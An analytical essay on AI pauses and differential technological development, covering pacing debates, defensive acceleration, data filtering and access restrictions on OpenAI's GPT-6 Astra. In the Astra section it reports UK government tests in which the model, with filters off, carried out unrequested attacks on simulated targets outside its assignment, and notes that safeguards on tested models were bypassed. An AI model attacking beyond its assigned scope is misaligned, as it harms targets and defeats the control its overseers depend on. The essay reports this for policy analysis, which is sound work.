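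The panel did see room for cooperation through two measures the two governments announced in September, a dialogue on AI risks and a channel for reporting incidents. It is unclear whether either is working yet. Scott Bessent and He Lifeng, the officials expected to follow up, do not appear to have met about it at November's Asia-Pacific summit in Shenzhen.

### Jumps, rivals and self-interest

A pause could make later progress more abrupt. If companies keep buying chips but cannot train larger models, they will have a lot of unused compute when the pause ends. If the largest training run normally grows fourfold each year, then after a two-year pause a company could go straight to a run 16 times as large as the last one, without having studied the models in between. Discoveries about better training methods could also accumulate during the pause.

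This is a good argument against a pause that ends all at once. A regulator could avoid most of the jump by raising the limit in steps, as in Koh and Sanguanmoo's model. If training runs could again grow no more than fourfold a year, each model would arrive about two years later than otherwise, and researchers would still see the intermediate models. A credible limit would also make companies less eager to buy chips they could not use for training. But the limit would have to hold when every company has the chips to exceed it, which is when companies would be most tempted to break the rules.

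A slowdown could also help less careful developers. Freedom Bunker reports Amodei's view that the leading American companies are rarely more than a few months apart and rarely more than six to twelve months ahead of Chinese ones. Anthropic's six-week delay would use up between an eighth and a quarter of a lead of six to twelve months if the rival continued at full speed. Scher and colleagues estimate that a Chinese company would catch up about six months into an American pause.

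Estimates of the US lead over China vary. Global Times' *US AI ‘slow down vs no moratorium’ is not real conflict* cites a Stanford report that puts the gap in performance at 2.7%, while Alberto thinks China is too far behind for a slowdown to threaten Western dominance. Export controls could preserve some of the lead, but they make China less willing to join an agreement. Carlsmith thinks advocates of slowing AI have been too reluctant to admit that it might help authoritarian governments. His point applies most to a long pause by democracies alone. A delay of a few weeks would be much less risky, but it would allow much less research.

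Some critics think the companies simply want to protect themselves. Ma Jihua, a telecoms analyst, told Global Times that leaders want everyone else to slow down while they carry on. Brivael Le Pogam, who co-founded an AI video company, argues that rules only rich companies can afford to follow would let incumbents keep newcomers out. He also complains that Amodei worries about aligning AI but not the officials who could switch it off.

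How fair this is depends on the rule. Expensive audits for every developer would favour large companies. A waiting period for models that advance the frontier would mostly constrain the companies already at the frontier, and MIRI's treaty would prevent them from training the models they are spending billions to build. But slower progress could protect a leader from being overtaken. OpenAI has reported a cost from its pause but has published no figure that outsiders could check. Anthropic's shares rose 5% on the day it announced its delay, so investors were apparently not alarmed, though one day's trading soon after a listing is weak evidence.

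Other critics think the companies are doing too little. Zvi Mowshowitz, in *On Dario’s Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*, considers even Anthropic's standards "woefully inadequate" and argues that Anthropic's race to superintelligence encourages others to race too. A company's motives matter less if evaluators can check what it does and the same rules bind its rivals. Le Pogam's worry about regulators is harder to answer. Carlsmith's comparison with aviation answers part of it, since a regulator that never owns a powerful model cannot use one to seize power. But that regulator could still favour the companies it knows best, or stop a model for political reasons.

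## Shaping particular capabilities instead of the overall pace

Slowing a whole field delays its medicines as well as its weapons. Governments and companies can instead try what Bostrom (2002), in *Existential Risks*, named differential technological development. He defined it as trying to "retard the implementation of dangerous technologies" and speed up beneficial ones, especially those that make other technologies less hazardous.

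Bostrom believed that people will probably build any feasible technology with large commercial potential. He reasoned that some people will evade any ban, and that with something like a self-replicating machine, one violation could defeat the ban's purpose. He thought policy could still change how fast each technology develops, and perhaps which comes first. In *Notes on Differential Technological Development*, Nielsen (2024) thinks this dismisses bans too quickly, because an imperfect ban can still be worth having, just as door locks are worth having even though they won't stop a determined burglar.

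The approach can therefore work even if a technology is inevitable in the end, as long as people can sometimes change the order in which technologies arrive. They can't when one technology requires another, as the steam engine required precise metalworking. But a defence often doesn't depend on the weapon it defends against, so it can be developed first.

Sandbrink, Hobbs and colleagues (2022), including Sandberg, developed the idea into a principle for research funders and regulators. They want funders and regulators to consider groups of technologies together and bring forward three kinds: safety technologies, which make the risky technology less dangerous; defensive technologies, which protect people from it; and substitutes, which do the same job with less risk. *Risk-sensitive innovation* (Sandbrink and colleagues, 2024) makes the same argument under a new name. A revised version of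 the 2022 paper presents the principle as one way to generate policy options, which governments should then assess more broadly.

A large enough quantum computer, for example, could break much of the encryption that protects bank transfers and private messages. Nobody has built one, but the American standards agency published its first quantum-resistant encryption methods in August 2024. These methods may come too late for some secrets, because spies can copy encrypted messages now and read them once they have such a computer.

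Sandberg points out that protective projects need less agreement than bans. If ten funders each have a 20% chance of backing a project, there is an 89% chance that at least one will. But if ten laboratories each have a 90% chance of respecting a ban, there is only a 35% chance that all ten will.

### Closing a six-month gap

Suppose an AI system that can break into most computer networks will be ready in 24 months, and the software that would stop it will be ready in 30. For six months, nobody would be protected from attackers using the system. A government could close this gap in several ways.

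| Policy | Danger arrives | Defence arrives | Months unprotected |
|---|---|---|---|
| Do nothing | Month 24 | Month 30 | 6 |
| Fund the defence so that work goes 25% faster | Month 24 | Month 24 | 0 |
| Delay the danger by six months | Month 30 | Month 30 | 0 |
| Fund the defence so that work goes 11% faster, and delay the danger by three months | Month 27 | Month 27 | 0 |

Starting late makes this much harder. If the government waits a year before funding the defence, engineers have 18 months of work left and 12 months to do it, so they must work 50% faster. If it waits 18 months, they must work twice as fast.

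The research may also help attackers. If each month gained on the defence brings the danger forward by half a month, the engineers have to gain 12 months to close the gap, and both technologies arrive in month 18. If each month gained brings the danger forward by a full month, no amount of funding will close the gap.

The dates are also only forecasts. If the error in each has a standard deviation of six months, and the errors are independent and follow a bell curve, the defence has a 24% chance of arriving first without any intervention. If the government makes the expected dates match, the chance rises to 50%. For a 90% chance, it would have to plan for the defence to arrive about 11 months before the danger, which means changing the schedule by 17 months instead of six.

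### Defensive acceleration

Vitalik Buterin, a co-founder of the cryptocurrency network Ethereum, proposed a version of this policy in his 2023 essay *My techno-optimism*. He calls it "d/acc", where the "d" can stand for defensive, decentralised or differential. He wants to accelerate technologies that make defence easier than attack, such as secure software, clean indoor air and early detection of epidemics. He also prefers defences that don't give a central authority more power. Bostrom's 2002 list of technologies worth promoting included surveillance, which Nielsen expects to increase risk unless people design it very differently.

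*Which Future?* (Nielsen, 2026) compares such defences to fire safety. People protect buildings from fire rather than trying to make matches that can't burn down houses. By 2014, Americans were spending more than $300 billion a year on fire safety, including fire-resistant materials, alarms and fire services. The comparison supports Buterin's strategy but also shows how expensive it could be. Fire defences also took countries many decades to build.

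*AI Governance to Avoid Extinction* (2025) doubts that defences would be good enough in every important area. Threats of retaliation may not deter terrorists who get advanced AI, so defenders would have to be able to stop each kind of attack. If there are eight kinds and the defence against each has an independent 90% chance of working, the chance that all eight work is 43%. This is a strong objection to relying on defence alone, but improving even one of the eight would still save lives. In January 2025, Buterin himself proposed a backup that would cut the world's available computing power by 90–99% for a year or two in an emergency.

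### Changing what inventors are paid to do

Markets already influence the direction of research. In *Power and Progress* (2023), the economists Daron Acemoglu and Simon Johnson argue that new technology can replace workers or make them more useful, and that the choice depends on incentives and who has power. They want governments to change those incentives through taxes, subsidies and stronger representation for workers. In 2020, Acemoglu and two colleagues estimated that the United States taxed labour at over 25% and equipment and software at about 5%, which encourages companies to automate even when a machine is no better than a worker.

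The car industry provides evidence that incentives can redirect invention. In a 2016 paper, Philippe Aghion and four colleagues studied car patents from 80 countries. When companies faced higher fuel prices, including taxes, they filed more patents for electric, hybrid and hydrogen technology and fewer for petrol and diesel engines. Companies also tended to keep inventing in fields they already had experience in, so an early change in direction can last.

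Fuel prices affected a choice between two fairly distinct kinds of engine, which counts against the claim that engineering alone determines what people invent. But it is harder to tax dangerous AI research and subsidise safe research if both start with the same model.

### Telling dangerous technologies from useful ones

To shape a technology, people have to foresee which capabilities will be dangerous, separate them from useful ones, and keep them separate once the technology is in use.

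They often fail to foresee the danger. In the 1960s, the Soviet physicist Pyotr Ufimtsev worked out how to design surfaces that reflect little radar. According to Sandberg, military censors saw no reason to keep his work secret, and American engineers later used it to design stealth bombers. Dangers are easier to foresee when they follow from a technology's basic features. Physicists knew that nuclear weapons would be far more destructive than ordinary explosives before anyone had built one, because nuclear reactions release so much more energy.

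Experts also disagree about what counts as protective. Nielsen notes that in a 2002 paper, Bostrom recommended developing superintelligence early, partly because it could help people defend themselves against dangerous nanotechnology. Few people would now call that a safety measure. Geoengineering could limit global warming, but in 2019 Bostrom warned against forms of it that would let individuals drastically alter the climate. Nielsen concludes that funders should keep reassessing the projects they support and get independent opinions.

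Separating good uses from bad ones gets harder as scientists understand more. Nielsen argues that "a deep enough understanding of reality is intrinsically dual use". A company developing a gene therapy may want a virus that can enter human cells without provoking the immune system, and someone designing a biological weapon would want the same thing.

Finally, safeguards only work if people use them. The United States began putting coded locks on its nuclear weapons in the 1960s, but many officers resented the locks. Sandberg cites a claim that the military may have deliberately set the codes to all zeros.

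### Restricting Astra's cyber features

OpenAI faced all three problems when it released GPT-6 Astra in September 2026. On 1 September, it said Astra was its first model to reach the "Critical" level for cyber capabilities in its safety framework. It began the release two days later with a public version that refuses advanced hacking requests. According to Axios' *OpenAI to limit access to Astra's most powerful cyber tools*, only a small group of testers would get the full capabilities. OpenAI plans to widen access gradually through a programme called Daybreak.

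Such a policy lets trusted defenders find and fix flaws before attackers have an equally good tool. *Asymmetry by Design* (2025) describes three approaches to giving defenders better access: promoting access, managing it, and denying it by default. The paper also considers which defenders to choose. Some critical organisations have weak security, so they need the help most but may be least able to use a powerful hacking tool or keep it safe.

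A head start helps only if people install the fixes. If the testers find 80% of the flaws an attacker could find with Astra, and users install 70% of the fixes, 44% of the flaws remain open to attack. The head start may also be short. In October 2025, the research group Epoch AI estimated that models with published weights were about three months behind the best models on average. If that is still roughly right, a hospital that takes six months to update its computers will get little protection.

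The restriction also hides Astra's ability without removing it. The UK's AI Security Institute tested a pre-release version with OpenAI's cyber filters switched off. The Next Web's *GPT-6 Astra ran simulated supply-chain attacks in UK government tests* reports that in 29.2% of runs, the model completed an unrequested attack on simulated targets outside its assignment. The figure for an earlier model, GPT-5.6 Sol, was 6.3%. These results show the kind of behavior the filters have to block, but because the filters were off, they don't measure how often the filters fail.

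Experts have bypassed the filters on other models. In its *Frontier AI Trends Report* of December 2025, the institute said it had found ways around the safeguards of every system it had tested. But safeguards were improving. Its experts needed ten minutes to get around one model's protections against biological misuse, and more than seven hours for a model released six months later. That would deter many casual users, but probably not a government.

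Restricting access can also hinder defenders. A security engineer at a small company may need to know exactly how an attack works to stop it, but the public model can refuse the engineer as well as the attacker. Giving more vetted engineers access reduces this problem but creates more accounts for attackers to steal. Choosing trustworthy users also does little about attacks that a model starts without being asked.

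### Leaving dangerous biology out of training

Developers can also try to prevent a model from learning a dangerous subject. The Arc Institute, a research organisation in California, trained a model called Evo 2 on DNA from roughly 128,000 genomes. The institute left out viruses that infect eukaryotes, the organisms whose cells have a nucleus, including all plants and animals. Nielsen reports that the model treated real human viruses as biologically implausible and was extremely bad at generating them.

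However, the institute published the model and its training code, so anyone with suitable data and enough compute can train it further. It warned in its paper that this might defeat the safeguard. James Black and colleagues tested this in 2025 by training Evo 2 further on viruses that infect humans. The training partly defeated the filter, but the recovered ability was weak. The model became better at predicting the sequences of viruses it had not seen. It also gained some ability to recognise variants of the covid virus that evade immunity, scoring 0.6 on a scale where 0.5 is guessing and 1 is perfect.

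Filtering has worked better in language models. For *Deep Ignorance* (2025), Kyle O'Brien, Stephen Casper and colleagues trained several models with 6.9 billion weights each, removing text related to biological threats from the training data of some. They then tried to teach the filtered models the missing material, using up to 300 million word fragments. The filtered models resisted this far better than models given safeguards after training. Filtering caused no observed loss of unrelated abilities and added less than 1% to the computation.

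Filtering dangerous information out of a model's training data is a large improvement on training the model to refuse. Nielsen describes a 2023 experiment in which researchers spent a few hundred dollars making an open model much more helpful to someone seeking a pandemic agent. But the filtered models in *Deep Ignorance* could still use dangerous information when it appeared in the prompt, as it would if the model could search the web. They were also small by current standards, and a more capable model might work out some of the missing knowledge from ordinary biology.

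The finding about unrelated abilities also doesn't account for researchers developing vaccines or gene therapies, who would lose most from filtering because they need models that understand human viruses. Nielsen expects their companies to put the missing data back. Filtering is therefore most useful for narrow subjects that few customers need. It would probably work less well for hacking, because a model that learns to write and repair software also learns much of what is needed to attack software.

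### AI that replaces workers or assists them

Some people want to shape AI's effect on jobs as well as its dangers. In *AI Could Actually Help Rebuild The Middle Class*, Autor (2024) argues that AI could let more workers do tasks that now require scarce expertise. Erik Brynjolfsson, Danielle Li and Lindsey Raymond found some evidence for this in a study of 5,172 customer-support agents. An AI assistant raised the number of problems the agents solved per hour by 15% on average, with larger gains for less experienced agents.

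Barnett and colleagues think such assistance is temporary. In their example, a cleaner with a better vacuum still has to be in the room, whereas a company could build a thousand autonomous robots and clean a thousand rooms at once. They conclude that in virtually every job, AI that replaces workers will eventually outcompete AI that assists them.

Drago replies that assistive AI is more useful today and has more potential customers, so its makers can improve it faster. He also argues that leading AI researchers are so scarce that their choice of employer affects which technology develops first. He wants them to build both highly capable tools for particular fields and personal AI systems that serve only their users. But he wrote in 2025, when AI agents were much less reliable than they are now. AI that does more of the research would also make those researchers less scarce.

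A simple example shows what the outcome depends on. Suppose a worker costs $40 an hour and completes four jobs an hour with an AI assistant that costs $1 per job. Each job then costs $11. An AI system working alone costs $3 per job, but each failure costs $200, while the worker catches every mistake. The cheaper option depends on how often the AI fails:

3 + 200 × failure rate < 11

so replacing the worker is cheaper if the AI fails in fewer than 4% of jobs.

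Policy can move this threshold. A 25% tax on wages raises the cost of the assisted job to $13.50, so the company replaces the worker once the failure rate is below 5.25%. With no wage tax but a law that makes the company pay $1,000 for each failure, the rate has to fall below 0.8% first. But if the AI never fails, replacing the worker is cheaper in every case. So Barnett and colleagues could be right about the long run, and taxes and liability could still give workers years to adapt.

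The line between assisting workers and replacing them is also less clear than either side suggests. If AI helps every customer support agent solve 15% more problems and the number of problems stays the same, the company needs 13% fewer agents. Whether AI assistance protects jobs depends partly on whether lower costs bring in more customers.

### How far subsidies changed solar power

Drago's main precedent is renewable energy. Solar power was once far too expensive to compete with coal, but governments and investors supported it until it could. According to Sandberg, the price of solar panels has fallen by about 20% each time the total quantity shipped has doubled. At that rate, the price falls to a tenth after a little over ten doublings, when the total shipped is about 1,250 times the original quantity.

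Germany created much of the early demand. Its renewable energy law of 2000 guaranteed owners of new solar panels about 51 euro cents per kilowatt-hour for 20 years, several times the ordinary price of electricity. Worldwide solar capacity grew from a little over 1 gigawatt in 2000 to about 40 in 2010. Under the 20% rule, those roughly five doublings would reduce prices by two-thirds. If capacity had doubled only twice without the subsidies, the reduction would have been 36%.

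This calculation assumes that prices fall because manufacturers make more panels. But lower prices may also increase production by attracting more buyers, and some improvements would have come with time anyway. Goksin Kavlak, James McNerney and Jessika Trancik addressed this in 2018 by tracing the fall in cost, about 97% between 1980 and 2012, to particular changes such as more efficient panels, cheaper silicon and larger factories. They attributed roughly 60% of the fall to policies that expanded the market. Government-funded research also contributed.

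Subsidies therefore very probably brought cheap solar power forward by years. It may have arrived eventually without them, since satellites and remote buildings already provided a small market. Drago also overstates the change when he writes that renewables provide close to half of all electricity. They made up nearly half of the world's generating capacity at the end of 2024 but produced only about a third of its electricity. World coal use reached a record that year, so a cheap substitute does not by itself remove the technology it was meant to replace.

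Making an AI assistant more reliable probably also makes it better at working alone, whereas making a better solar panel doesn't improve a coal plant.

### When one model improves at everything

The same problem affects every attempt to shape AI. Developers improve general-purpose models with more compute, more data and better training methods, which may make a model better at medicine, programming and hacking at once. Sandberg thinks differential development works less well for general-purpose technologies because their effects are varied and hard to predict. In *Safetywashing* (2024), Richard Ren and colleagues found that a single measure of general ability explained roughly three-quarters of the variation in models' scores on a range of standard tests.

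That is strong evidence that most capabilities won't develop separately, but it leaves some room for choice. The data-filtering experiments show that developers can limit a model's ability in a narrow subject while the rest of the model improves. Developers can also choose which products to build with a general model. The same model could search a hospital's software for flaws or write malicious code, and funders can pay for much more of the security work.

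General progress can also leave defences further behind the dangers they address. *Measuring AI R&D Automation* (2026) warns that AI could speed up research on capabilities more than research on safety, because safety is harder to measure. The paper also points out that human institutions may not speed up at all. Suppose the 30 months needed for the defence in the earlier example consist of 18 months of research and 12 months of testing and installation by people. If AI doubles the speed of all research, the danger arrives in month 12 and the defence in month 21. The defence arrives sooner, but the gap grows from six months to nine.

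More research funding would have limited effect in that case. Even if the research took no time, testing and installation would take 12 months, so the defence would be ready in month 12, just as the danger arrived. Governments could save more time by preparing for testing and installation during the research, for example by agreeing on the tests and paying hospitals to replace computers that can't receive updates.
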